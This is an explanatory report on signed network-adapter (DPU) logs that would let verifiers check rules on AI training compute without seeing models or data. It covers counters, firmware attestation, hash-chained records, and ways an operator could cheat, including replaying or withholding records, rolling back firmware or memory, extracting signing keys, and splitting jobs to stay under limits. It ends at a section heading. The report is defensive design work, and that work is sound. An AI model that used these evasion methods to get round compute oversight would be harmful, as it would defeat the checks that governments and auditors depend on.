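# Attested compute logs from data processing units: proving how AI clusters are used without showing what they compute

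## What an attested compute log is and who would read it

An attested compute log is a series of short signed records of how much the machines in an AI data centre communicated and for how long, made by the data centre's network hardware. It is meant to let an outsider check a rule about AI computing, such as a ceiling on the size of a training run, without the operator revealing its model, data or customers' names. The records would come from the data processing unit (DPU), a network adapter that has its own processors, memory and firmware and runs separately from the server it sits in. Companies sell the parts, and researchers have published several related schemes since 2023, but nobody appears to have deployed a log of this kind.

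One record, with invented values, might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Device | DPU 7C41, with its public key |
| Reporting window | 1 October 2026, 00:00 to 24:00 UTC |
| Bytes sent | 1,468 terabytes |
| Bytes received | 1,471 terabytes |
| Peers | 14 |
| Job start and end | 02:10 and 22:40 |
| Firmware measurement | 9f3c…e1, a fingerprint of the running firmware |
| Signature | a value computed over all the lines above with the device's private key |

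An outsider who trusts this record learns that the job lasted 20.5 hours. If the job accounted for nearly all the traffic, the adapter sent about 159 gigabits per second on average, or 40 per cent of a 400-gigabit port's capacity, to only 14 other adapters. If the operator had declared the machine idle that day, the record would contradict that declaration.

The outsider cannot see the content of the traffic, so the same totals could come from updates to a model in training or from a very large backup. They also do not learn how many arithmetic operations the chips behind the adapter performed, which is the unit lawmakers have used for their thresholds. Converting bytes into operations requires further assumptions about the model and how its owner spread it over machines. The job times also deserve some suspicion, because a network adapter handles packets, and jobs exist only in the cluster's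 scheduling software. Either the operator supplies the two times or the firmware infers them from when traffic starts and stops. This log covers only one adapter for one day, and the site may have tens of thousands of adapters.

### Who checks whom

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), a proposal for monitoring large training runs, calls the two sides the Prover and the Verifier, names that much of the later literature also uses. The Prover wants to show that it follows a rule, and the Verifier checks whether it does. For a compute log, the Prover is whoever runs the cluster. Shavit treats the Prover as a "covert adversary", which may gain from breaking the rule but will break it only if it can still look compliant. That assumption suits compute logs well, because a party that doesn't mind getting caught has no reason to forge one.

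The less a Verifier trusts the Prover, the more evidence it needs. An auditor hired by the operator, perhaps to back up a promise to customers, needs relatively little. The auditor can visit the site and compare the log with the scheduler's files, and the most likely problems are mistakes and omissions that suit the operator.

A domestic regulator starts with less goodwill, but Shavit notes that regulators can impose civil and criminal penalties and require firms to keep records. The firms it oversees have their own engineers, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects commercial evaders to attack logic more than the physical chips, such as by altering firmware where start-up checks are weak or reshaping a workload to resemble something else. Existing techniques can in principle stop much of this.

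A rival state is the hardest reader to satisfy, because it cannot subpoena anyone and must assume that the Prover can open devices in a well-equipped laboratory. Ansari argues that editing chips one at a time does not scale to thousands of them, and worries more about a backdoor inserted during design or manufacturing, which would affect a whole production run. Ansari recommends requiring that tampering be detectable, as in nuclear inspections, rather than requiring unbreakable hardware.

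The Prover may also distrust the Verifier. A government that lets a rival read its logs will wonder what else the rival can deduce from them, such as when a military cluster is busy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. A state believes the openness that would demonstrate its compliance will also make it less secure. Under many agreements each state would be both Prover and Verifier, so it would have to design a log that it is willing both to rely on and to hand over.

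### The machines and the links between them

An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processor (GPU), that does the heavy arithmetic of AI. Training is the process that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators as an example of what a leading developer uses to train a model. Large training runs last for weeks or months. Each accelerator works on a share of the problem, so the chips must keep exchanging results. Inference means using the finished model to answer requests, and Shavit (2023) described it as needing far less bandwidth between chips. A network log is of interest because it could show this difference.

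*In-Network Memory Access* (2025) describes a "SmartNIC" as a network card with an added processing unit, but notes that vendors define the term differently. It counts cards built around DPUs, such as AMD's Pollara 400, as one type. A DPU is close to a small server. The Nvidia BlueField-3 that *SkimROOT* (2025), a paper on filtering particle-physics data, used for its prototype runs Ubuntu on 16 Arm cores, with 32 gigabytes of memory and a 400-gigabit network connection. In one of its two modes, all traffic to and from the server passes through the DPU's packet processing, while in the other, traffic can bypass the DPU on its way to the server. A logging scheme would therefore have to fix the mode as well as the firmware.

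The case for placing the log on a network adapter rests mostly on the adapter's position. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), part of a series on secure governance hardware, points out that the adapter handles the data leaving each machine and sits at a natural security boundary. It also notes that the adapter usually has a simpler architecture than a server's main processor, which gives attackers less to exploit.

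The adapter handles only some of the cluster's traffic, however. The reference design in NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* has three separate networks: an "east-west" network that joins the accelerators of different servers, a "north-south" network between the servers and the rest of the data centre, and a management network. Traffic between servers (inter-node traffic) crosses an adapter. Accelerators inside one server or rack also have faster links, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, and data on those links never reaches the adapter. A job that fits inside one rack could therefore leave almost no trace in the log, however heavily it used the chips.

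### The cryptography in brief

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the file gives an unrelated hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The firmware measurement in the invented record is a hash.

The device uses its private key to compute a digital signature for a message. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message, but the signature doesn't prove that the message is true.

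A commitment lets the Prover fix a statement now and reveal it later. The Prover publishes a hash of the record, and when it reveals the record, the Verifier recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. A reader could otherwise work out a byte total early by hashing every plausible total until one matched, so the Prover adds a long random value to the record before hashing it.

A Merkle root is a commitment to many items at once. The Prover hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single value, the root, remains. For a site with 100,000 records, the Prover can later show that any one of them belongs to the set by disclosing only that record and 17 hashes.

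Attestation is a device's signed statement of its identity and the firmware it is running. Ansari describes how this works on Nvidia's H100 accelerator, where the manufacturer fuses keys into the chip, the start-up process accepts only firmware with a valid signature, and a separate secure processor checks the resulting report. Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program counts correctly.

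### How the idea took shape

Shavit's proposal relied on snapshots of model weights rather than a network log. Firmware on each accelerator would occasionally save the weights in its memory, and the owner would keep a transcript of the training run. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that retraining from the transcript would have produced the saved weights. Chip-producing countries would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could secretly stockpile them.

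A DPU log would keep this framework of attested firmware, sampling and a hardware inventory, but would record byte totals instead of weight snapshots. Byte totals are weaker evidence because they can't tie a chip to a particular training run, as a weight snapshot does. In return, the Verifier gets a record that contains no part of the model and requires no change to the accelerator. Leaving the accelerator unchanged matters because, as Shavit conceded, firms had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his scheme requires.

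Early proposals about network traffic were to restrict it. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a "Fixed Set", in which a chip would communicate at full speed only with a preauthorised group and slowly with everything outside it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) developed the idea in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another and an outside connection that is fast enough for the text a model serves to users but too slow for the updates a distributed training run must exchange. They thought minor modifications to existing technology would probably be enough, given monitoring and physical access to the site, without inspecting the operator's code.

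The same report describes compute accounting, which is where a log would be most useful. Under this approach, a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, lets a Verifier test the entries, and argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained to hide a forbidden run. DPU records could be used to check such a registry but could hardly replace it.

O'Gara and colleagues propose something closer to an attested compute log. They include network cards and switches in the hardware that could support governance, and they suggest verifiable measurements of workload size or operating hours that wouldn't require a developer to reveal its weights. They also say that firmware or driver updates may be enough for some mechanisms if the hardware already has the right security features. Their paper came from a workshop and mostly sets out open questions, so it supports the idea but doesn't show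 that it works.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into showing that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and showing that there are no undeclared uses. It describes six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes. One layer consists of network taps, which are separate devices, vetted by both sides, that intercept the data passing between chips. A DPU log fits this scheme awkwardly because the adapter is outside the accelerator, as a tap is, but belongs to the Prover and carries the traffic it counts. Baker and colleagues expect the chip-based and device-based layers to remain open to circumvention until research makes substantial progress, and they call for pilot programmes and deliberate attempts to break the designs.

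Harack and colleagues reached a compatible estimate, judging that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified if states had to start immediately, but could be after five years of serious effort. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which pursues the tap approach, treats the Scher, Baker and Harack reports as the field's three major works.

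### Network monitoring in the 2026 taxonomy

Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts 20 hardware-level mechanisms by function and rates each on a four-step scale from currently deployable to speculative. It has no entry for DPUs or network adapters, but network traffic appears under other headings, with very different ratings.

Ordinary cloud metadata is the most mature option. Providers already collect data on bandwidth use, chip-hours and power draw for billing and fraud detection, and Ansari rates this as deployable now. The metadata is incomplete, because each provider has figures only for its own customers and none for machines that a company runs on its own premises.

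Workload classification builds on the same data. Classifiers that combined power use and network bandwidth with readings from inside the servers identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. Those results come from settings where operators cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against an operator who disguises the work. Accuracy also falls when a training run spans several providers.

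Limits on networking are less promising. Ansari considers external limits on cluster size a near-term possibility and limits inside the chip speculative. Ansari doubts that either will stay useful for long, because startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Training methods that need so little communication would also leave less traffic to count in a log.

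The H100 accelerator already counts operations, memory accesses and link traffic. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest metering method, but Ansari judges it the weakest against a determined cheat, because engineers built the counters for debugging and firmware interfaces give access to them. Byte counters in network adapters also exist mainly for operations and fault-finding, so the objection probably applies to DPUs too.

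Overall, Ansari finds that the tools that work now suit a domestic regulator with cooperative companies, while the tools a treaty would need most are the least developed. For mechanisms built into chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have them. A scheme that runs on DPUs already in place might avoid part of that wait, but nobody has shown that it could meet a treaty's standard. Ansari's ratings are one person's reading of the published literature, and DPUs may be missing from the list because people have written so little about them.

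### What exists, and what any law requires

Buyers can already get DPUs, software that gathers network telemetry, and accelerators that attest to their firmware. But there is no agreed record that binds the totals to an attested device, and no reader has the right to demand one.

The laws that Ansari reviews do not create such a reader. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required reports on clusters that exceeded both 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second and 100 gigabits per second of networking, but a later order revoked it in January 2025. Britain relied on voluntary testing. Ansari found that, as of April 2026, all three approaches relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking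 them.

As introduced, the proposed US Chip Security Act would require security mechanisms in advanced AI chips before export, possibly including periodic location checks, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. A location check can reveal that someone has smuggled a chip, but not what the chip computes. There appears to be no public pilot of signed network logs.

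### Three conditions

Every reader of such a log relies on a correct count, a genuine signature and a complete set of records. The count can be wrong even without forgery, since a counter may reset or skip a class of traffic, and an operator can inflate the total by sending junk data between two machines.

The signature is trustworthy only if the private key has never left the device and the device was running firmware that the Verifier approved. An operator who extracts the key can sign any numbers it likes on another computer. Scher and Thiergart regard key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their own location, and a DPU that reports its own traffic is vulnerable in the same way.

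A complete log must cover every machine as well as every byte. Suppose a site has 10,000 adapters and the operator hands over accurate records from 9,000. Every signature will verify, but the forbidden job may be running on the other thousand. Serial numbers on the records would expose any missing from a known device's series, but they would not reveal a device the Verifier doesn't know about. Shavit's solution is to track accelerators from the factory onwards. A DPU log would need a similar inventory of the adapters and the accelerators and cables behind them.

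## What a network adapter can count

A network adapter counts the same traffic in several places, and the totals can differ widely, so a usage record has to specify the exact counter behind each figure. The table compares the fields of the invented record with what is listed in the *DOCA Telemetry Service Guide*, NVIDIA's manual for the program that collects readings on its BlueField DPUs.

| Field | Where the number arises | Ready-made today? |
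|---|---|---|
| Bytes and packets | Hardware counters on the adapter | Yes |
| Distinct remote peers | Software on the DPU's own processors | No, but a program could add it |
| Open connections | Adapter hardware and firmware, at the request of the server's driver | Only in part |
| Start and end of activity | Software that reads the byte counter again and again | The readings, but not the times |
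| Start and end of a job | The cluster's scheduler | No |

### Traffic that bypasses the processor

In ordinary networking, a program hands its data to the operating system, which copies it, splits it into packets and passes them to the adapter. This takes up time on the server's main processor, so AI clusters use remote direct memory access (RDMA) instead. Two programs first register areas of memory with their adapters and set up a connection. The sending program then gives its adapter a short instruction with a memory address, a length and a destination. The adapter fetches the data and sends it, and the adapter at the other end writes it directly into memory. That memory can belong to an accelerator, in which case the data bypasses the main processor at both ends.

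A counter in the operating system would miss nearly all of this traffic. But the adapter builds every packet and needs the length and destination to do so. It can therefore count the volume and record the endpoints even if the program encrypted the data beforehand.

For each virtual port, which connects the server to a small switch inside the adapter, NVIDIA lists one set of byte counters that excludes RDMA and another that covers only RDMA. A log based on the first set could show a machine as almost idle during a training run. The counters on the physical port, where the cable plugs in, are a safer choice because they cover both kinds of traffic, though they also include backups, monitoring and any other traffic on the cable.

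### Bytes and packets

Two of the port counters that NVIDIA documents, those for data sent and data received, count in four-byte words. They would show the 1,468 terabytes in the invented record as 367 trillion, and a Verifier who read that number as bytes would underestimate the traffic by a factor of four.

Headers add a smaller error. NVIDIA's physical-port counter for received bytes includes the Ethernet header and the checksum at the end of each packet. In RDMA over Ethernet, the headers and checksums usually come to about 60 bytes per packet. That adds 1.5 per cent to a packet with 4,096 bytes of data but almost a quarter to one with 256 bytes. The adapter also counts received packets in each of ten size ranges, and a Verifier could use those counts to estimate the overhead.

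Packet totals can differ even when no one is cheating. One of NVIDIA's counters may include damaged packets, while another leaves out packets the adapter discarded because of errors.

Retransmission inflates the count of bytes sent. When the network loses a packet, the sender repeats it and sometimes also repeats the packets that followed it, so a congested network carries more traffic than the work requires. NVIDIA's adapters keep separate counts of duplicate requests, packets out of sequence and expired timers. These counters record packets and events, not bytes, so they allow only a rough correction to the byte count. The correction should be small on a healthy network.

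Aggregation inside switches can have a much larger effect, and it lowers the count. Servers that train a model together regularly add up their updates so that each ends up with the same sum. In the common "ring" method, each of N servers sends about 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the update. With 64 servers and an update of 10 gigabytes, that is 19.7 gigabytes each. If the switches do the adding, each server sends its 10 gigabytes once and receives the sum, so the same training takes about half the bytes. This is a practical concern because NVIDIA lists in-network computing among the features of its BlueField-4 DPU. The Verifier can't tell from a byte total which method the servers used, so the Prover would have to declare it or the Verifier would have to allow for both.

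Every counter also wraps, or returns to zero, after reaching its largest value. A port running at 800 gigabits per second carries 100 billion bytes per second in each direction. A 32-bit byte counter can hold about 4.29 billion, so it wraps after 0.043 seconds. NVIDIA's telemetry service reads most counters once a second by default. A 32-bit counter could wrap 23 times between readings, and the readings wouldn't show how many wraps occurred. A usage log therefore needs 64-bit counters, which hold about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> bytes and would take nearly six years to wrap at that speed.

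Resets are harder to rule out. A counter may return to zero when the device restarts, and software can also reset some counters. NVIDIA warns that its tool for measuring the performance of the DPU's processors repeatedly resets a group of counters that measure activity inside the chip rather than traffic at the port. This shows how one program on a DPU can spoil another's readings. A reset may go unnoticed if a record contains only a daily total. It would be much easier to spot if the record also included the first and last readings and a count of restarts.

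For one large family of counters, the service reports −1 when it cannot collect a value, but the operator can set it to report 0 instead. The logging scheme would have to forbid that setting, because with it a 0 could mean either that a port was idle or that it was not measured.

### Peers and connections

A byte total needs only one running number, but counting distinct peers requires keeping a list of addresses and checking new traffic against it. NVIDIA's lists of port counters don't include a peer count, so software on the DPU's processors would have to produce one. That software could pass its data to the telemetry service through NVIDIA's *DOCA Telemetry Exporter*, which supports NetFlow, a common format for summarising traffic between pairs of addresses. Someone would still need to write the software and have it vetted.

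The program would also have to keep up with the traffic. An 800-gigabit-per-second port can carry about 24 million packets per second, each with 4,096 bytes of data. Inspecting every packet in software is probably impractical, so the program would more likely set up a hardware counter for each destination and read the counters.

Counting addresses gives only an approximate count of machines. A server with four adapters may appear as four peers. Many clouds wrap a customer's packets inside other packets, so the count depends on whether the program reads the inner or the outer address. A monitoring server that exchanges a few kilobytes counts the same as a machine that exchanges a hundred terabytes, unless the record sets a minimum volume.

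Even with a perfect peer count, a Verifier could infer little about the size of a job. In the ring method, each server sends to one neighbour and receives from another, so a job on 1,000 servers might show only two peers per adapter. The 14 peers in the invented record could come from a job on 15 machines or on several thousand. If the switches do the adding, the servers may exchange data with a switch instead of with one another, which would reduce the count further. To learn how far a job extends, a Verifier would have to know which adapters were in contact and link their records, which would reveal more about the site.

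The number of open connections is an even weaker measure. Each end of an RDMA connection has a queue for sending and a queue for receiving, together called a queue pair. NVIDIA explains that software can associate a queue pair with a set of counters, but if several queue pairs share a set, the counters give only their combined total. The telemetry service also counts incoming requests for one type of connection, but not how many connections are open at a given moment. The number open changes over time, so a record would have to give a maximum or an average.

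The number of connections also depends heavily on software settings. A program may open many connections to the same peer for speed and leave them open when it has nothing to send. An operator could therefore multiply the count without changing the work.

### Activity and jobs

A running byte total does not record when traffic flowed. To find when activity began, software has to read the counter at intervals and look for when it starts rising faster than some threshold. The default interval of one second is short enough for a log that reports hours. NVIDIA also offers a high-frequency mode, which by default takes 10,000 samples a second for 30 seconds, but intends it for short investigations because it produces so much data. If the telemetry service restarts, the hardware can keep counting and preserve the total, but the software cannot determine when during the interruption the traffic flowed.

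Grouping activity into jobs is much less reliable. The adapter does not need a job number to deliver a packet, so software on the DPU can only infer jobs from gaps in the traffic. The result depends on how long a gap must be to count as a break between jobs.

Suppose the job in the invented record, which ran from 02:10 to 22:40, stopped for 15 minutes at noon because a machine failed. If the log counts a job as finished after ten minutes without traffic, it shows two jobs, one of 9 hours 50 minutes and one of 10 hours 25 minutes. If the threshold is 30 minutes, it shows a single job of 20.5 hours. Under either rule, two jobs that run back to back or share a server look like one. Background traffic may also keep the port from ever going idle. An operator who knows the rule can add pauses to a long run so that every apparent job stays below a limit.

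Total active time would be a more robust field. In this example it is 20 hours 15 minutes under both rules, and splitting the run into pieces does not reduce it.

The other option is to take job start and end times from the scheduler. These are the real job boundaries if the Prover is honest, but the Prover runs the scheduler and can split or rename jobs. A DPU could record when it received each declaration, which would make it harder for the Prover to change it later. The Verifier could then compare the declarations with the traffic, which might expose a job that continued after its declared end, but not one long run declared as ten short ones. NVIDIA's telemetry service has a similar weakness. It can label a port's readings as "compute" or "storage", but it takes the labels from a text file that the operator edits.

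DPU software can gather more than traffic figures. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026) describes Argus, a security service that runs on the DPU and examines the server's memory. Argus reports new processes and hashes of running programs. When it finds a "reverse shell" (a connection that intruders use to control a machine), it also reports the addresses and the number of bytes transferred. The times at which processes start and stop would identify jobs better than gaps in the traffic. But reading the server's memory gives up much of the confidentiality that makes byte totals attractive, and the operator could still run several jobs in one process.

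### What current DPUs provide

BlueField DPUs already have some of the separation that a log would need. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* (2026) describes a BlueField-3 deployment that treats the DPU's server as untrusted. Administrators manage the DPU through a separate controller and a separate "out-of-band" network. The DPU appears to the server as a standard network card, and the server cannot access its management functions. The BlueField software includes a telemetry service that starts automatically when the DPU boots.

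This arrangement should prevent a customer who rents the whole server from altering the counts. It does much less to stop the Prover, which usually owns the server, sets the controller's password and can disable the telemetry service or exclude selected ports by editing a file.

Another difficulty is that a log from the DPU alone would cover users' requests but could miss most of the traffic between accelerators, which is the traffic that matters most for a rule about training. NVIDIA explains that cloud providers now use BlueField DPUs to manage the outward-facing north-south network. Other adapters, which NVIDIA calls SuperNICs, serve the east-west network between accelerators. NVIDIA's ConnectX adapters also have counters, and NVIDIA supplies software for sampling them on ConnectX-7 and ConnectX-8. In the traditional design, however, software on the server configures these adapters, so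 the DPU's separation from the server does not protect them.

NVIDIA announced Astra, a design for its newest systems, at the CES trade show in 2026. Dedicated connections link a BlueField-4 DPU to the ConnectX-9 SuperNICs in the same compute tray, the unit that holds the processors and accelerators, so the DPU can configure and monitor the SuperNICs without using the server's main processor. Customers can send data through the SuperNICs but cannot manage them.

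According to ServeTheHome's conference report *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), each tray has four accelerator links of 1.6 terabits per second and an 800-gigabit link to the DPU. The DPU's own link therefore provides only a ninth of the tray's network capacity, and Astra extends the DPU's coverage to the other eight-ninths. NVIDIA claimed that Astra collects telemetry at full network speed without involving the server. In a live demonstration, the DPU displayed the traffic on all the ConnectX-9 adapters.

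A demonstration by the manufacturer does not establish that the counts are accurate. ServeTheHome also understood the connections between the DPU and the SuperNICs to be for management, which would mean that the accelerators' data does not pass through the DPU. The DPU would then be attesting to counts made by the SuperNICs, and the log would depend on the firmware of both. NVIDIA says Astra is available only on "select" Rubin systems, so it does not help with clusters already in use. It also does not cover links inside the rack.

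NVIDIA does not appear to sign any of these counters today. The BlueField-4 datasheet lists device attestation but not signed traffic totals. The telemetry service can send its readings encrypted and use a certificate to identify the sender, but the operator supplies the certificate's key as an ordinary file. The encryption protects the readings only in transit, so whoever runs the collector can change them afterwards, and a Verifier who receives the edited file would have no signature to check.

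## How counts become signed records

BlueField DPUs already sign a list of facts about their own firmware, using two standards. The Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE) defines how a device derives its identity each time it starts. The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) defines the messages an outsider uses to request proof of that identity. A signed usage record could use both standards, but neither has a ready-made field for traffic totals.

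### From a secret in the chip to a signed reply

The chain starts with a random number that the manufacturer places in the chip. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), the industry specification for DICE, names this number the Unique Device Secret and allows only DICE itself to read it. At every reset, DICE hashes the first piece of firmware that is about to run and mixes the hash with the secret. If K is the secret and F is that firmware, one permitted formula is

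HMAC(K, hash(F))

HMAC is a standard way to hash a message with a key so that only someone with the key can compute the result. DICE then blocks access to K, erases any trace of it from memory and passes the result to the firmware. Nobody can feasibly recover K from the result. If someone replaces F, the result changes, so malware cannot obtain the approved firmware's value.

The device can use this value to make its signing keys. In the design described by Trusted Firmware (2022), an open-source firmware project, early start-up code creates two key pairs. The first is a long-term identity whose private key never leaves that code. The second is an "alias" key, which the code passes to the device's ordinary firmware.

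Secure boot, which NVIDIA lists among the BlueField-4's features, blocks firmware that lacks a valid signature from the manufacturer. But an old version with a known flaw may still have a valid signature, so the Verifier needs the hash to know which version the device loaded.

The Verifier also needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a real DPU. This comes from a chain of certificates, each of which authenticates the key in the next. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes a chain of six. The first three come with the DPU's software image, and NVIDIA stores the fourth in write-protected memory during production. The DPU generates the last two whenever it boots. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first changeable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The DPU signs its replies with the private key that matches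 the sixth certificate. Because the last two certificates change with the firmware, a usage log would have to identify each DPU by its fourth certificate.

A certificate chain and a signed list of hashes could be old data replayed. The Verifier therefore sends a random 32-byte value, called a nonce, and the device includes it in what it signs. Sfyrakis and Gross (2020), in *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures*, describe the general pattern as challenge, attest and verify. On BlueField, the request goes through a small management computer on the DPU, according to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*. The Prover normally holds the password to that computer, so it can delay or block the exchange, but it cannot alter the reply without invalidating the signature.

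A fresh signature can cover an old measurement. SPDM, a standard maintained by the industry body DMTF, permits devices that measure their firmware only at reset. The text of the standard, *DSP0274 1.4.0*, says that anyone who needs a new measurement from such a device should reset it first. Each device declares which kind it is, so the Verifier can find out. The reply also includes 32 random bytes generated by the device, which could carry hidden information.

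### What BlueField signs today

NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements* lists 11 values, none of which is a traffic count. One is a version number, and three are hashes of the firmware for the network hardware, the Arm processors and the security controller. Two cover the rollback counters, which guard against a return to older firmware. Four cover security settings, and the last identifies the device model. The feature seems to be recent, since another edition of the document lists support as coming "in a future release".

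The Verifier checks the hashes by comparing them with reference values. NVIDIA publishes these values for the firmware hashes but not for the rollback counters or the security settings, because those depend on the individual device. An inspector would have to record the counters and settings on a first visit and ask for an explanation if they later changed.

NVIDIA is thus the source of most of the evidence. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes the company as both the endorser of its devices and the supplier of the reference values. That may be good enough for an American auditor, but a Chinese Verifier would have to trust an American company in both roles or insist on examining the firmware and the manufacturing process. Whoever can sign new firmware can change what the adapter counts. The manufacturer may also be able to update DICE itself,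 and the Trusted Computing Group warns that such updates do not show up in the derived value, so customers have to trust them.

DMTF's SPDM standard lets the manufacturer decide what to report under 239 of the measurement numbers. A reply can also contain up to 1,024 bytes of device-specific data, which the signature covers. NVIDIA could therefore probably update its firmware to return a signed traffic total in bytes, with no change to SPDM.

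Byte totals would be the easiest to include, because BlueField-3 already signs a hash of the network firmware that produces them. A peer count would come from a program on the Arm processors. NVIDIA's list covers the Arm firmware but not the operating system or the programs that run on it, so a trustworthy peer count would need hashes of the counting program and its settings file.

NVIDIA also offers attestation on the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 adapters that usually carry the traffic between accelerators. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026) made SPDM an international standard in February 2026, which may make it easier to write into a treaty. Products lag behind the standard, however. BlueField-4 supports versions 1.1 and 1.2, and the industry group DMTF published version 1.2 in 2021.

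### Building the log

A signed total is of little use if the Prover can choose which totals to hand over, so the records have to depend on one another and reach the Verifier on a schedule. No manufacturer or standards body appears to have defined a format for such records, but one can be built with existing cryptography. The example layout below uses 48-byte hashes and the 96-byte signatures that BlueField already produces, and takes up 300 bytes.

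| Field | Bytes | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter's identity | 16 | Links the record to a known device |
| Sequence number | 8 | Exposes missing or repeated records |
| Window number | 8 | Gives the five minutes that the record covers |
| Restart count | 4 | Explains a counter that has returned to zero |
| First and last readings of bytes sent and received | 32 | Gives the totals and connects one window to the next |
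| Peers | 4 | Gives the number of other adapters contacted |
| Active seconds | 4 | Gives the time in use |
| Firmware measurement | 48 | Identifies the firmware that did the counting |
| Verifier's latest random value | 32 | Proves that the record is no older than this value |
| Hash of the previous record | 48 | Fixes everything that came before |
| Signature | 96 | Covers all the lines above |

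The hash of the previous record turns the separate records into a chain. Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues (2025), in *TNIC*, a design for a trusted network adapter, include a log of this type. If r<sub>i</sub> is record number i, its running hash is

d<sub>i</sub> = hash(r<sub>i</sub>, i, d<sub>i−1</sub>), with d<sub>0</sub> = 0

Suppose the Prover edits record 500. The record's hash no longer matches the one stored in record 501. To repair the mismatch, the Prover would have to edit record 501 and every later record, but it cannot sign any of them without the device's key. A Verifier who holds only the latest record can therefore detect a change to any earlier one.

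Each adapter has its own chain. At the end of each window, a collecting program at the site puts the new records in an agreed order, with one place for each adapter, and computes their Merkle root. If an adapter has sent nothing, the program marks its place as empty. The Prover then deposits the root with the Verifier. At a site with 10,000 adapters, proving later that a record is included in the root takes 14 hashes, or 672 bytes of extra data.

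The Verifier publishes a new random value before each window starts, and every adapter copies it into its next record. The adapter must have signed the record after the Verifier published the value and before the Prover deposited the root. The Verifier can therefore date the record to within a few minutes without trusting the DPU's clock. One value serves the whole site, which avoids a problem that Sfyrakis and Gross raise about large networks, where challenging devices one at a time is too slow.

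The volume of data is small. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so 10,000 adapters produce 2.88 million records. At 300 bytes each, that is 864 megabytes a day, or about 315 gigabytes a year. The entire site sends an average of 80 kilobits per second, and the Verifier has to check about 33 signatures per second, which an ordinary server can do. Certificates add little, because an adapter needs to send new ones only after a restart. If the Prover deposits only the roots and keeps the records for inspection, the Verifier receives about 14 kilobytes a day.

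### Replay, rollback and deletion

The simplest fraud is for the Prover to save the records from a quiet day and submit them again on a busy one. The signatures would be genuine, but the records would fail both checks because they contain the Verifier's old random values and sequence numbers that the Prover has already used.

The Prover could roll back the DPU's firmware to an older version, perhaps one that miscounts. The firmware measurement in the record would reveal this if the Verifier keeps a list of versions it accepts. The Prover could also roll back the DPU's memory to an earlier state. If each record covers five minutes and numbering starts at midnight, record 144 ends at noon. The Prover could save the DPU's state at noon and let it sign record 145. If the total were unwelcome, the Prover could restore the saved state and have the DPU sign a different record 145. Both versions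 would have valid signatures and follow correctly from record 144.

The deposit limits this trick, because once the Verifier holds the root for a window, a second version will not match it. The operator can still try the trick in the few minutes before the deposit is due. To prevent this, the DPU needs a counter that can only go up, kept in permanent memory, so that it never signs the same sequence number twice.

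Deleting a record from the middle of a chain leaves a jump in the sequence numbers and a hash that matches no remaining record. The deletion doesn't hide the traffic either, because the readings are running totals. The bytes from the missing window still show up in the difference between the last reading before it and the first reading after it. A restart in the same window could erase that difference, but the restart count would record the restart.

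The end of a chain is more vulnerable. If the Prover withholds the latest 50 records, the remaining chain is shorter but has no visible fault. If an adapter signed records only when it had traffic to report, the Verifier could not tell an idle adapter from a busy one whose records the Prover had withheld. Every adapter therefore has to sign a "heartbeat" record in every window, even if all its totals are zero, so that any missing record requires an explanation.

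Machines break, so the Verifier will have to accept some missing records. If it tolerates half a per cent, this site could omit 14,400 records a day, which together cover 1,200 hours of adapter time, as much as 50 adapters running all day. A Prover could hide work inside that allowance. The Verifier could make this harder by limiting the missing records for each adapter as well as for the site, and by asking to see the broken parts.

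The Prover may also want to delete old records for ordinary reasons, such as saving storage space. Before the log that Giantsidi and colleagues built discards entries, it signs a new entry stating where the remaining log begins. It also keeps a second log of all such changes. A reader can then tell an announced deletion from a secret one.

The Prover might also give different readers different versions of the log. A DPU that signs each sequence number only once will not produce two versions of a record, but the collecting program is ordinary software under the Prover's control. It could compute one root that includes an adapter's record and another that marks the adapter as silent. Each reader would see a consistent log, and the signatures alone would not reveal the difference. Readers can detect it by comparing the 48-byte roots they received for each window, or by requiring the Prover to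 publish them.

### TNIC, a trusted network adapter

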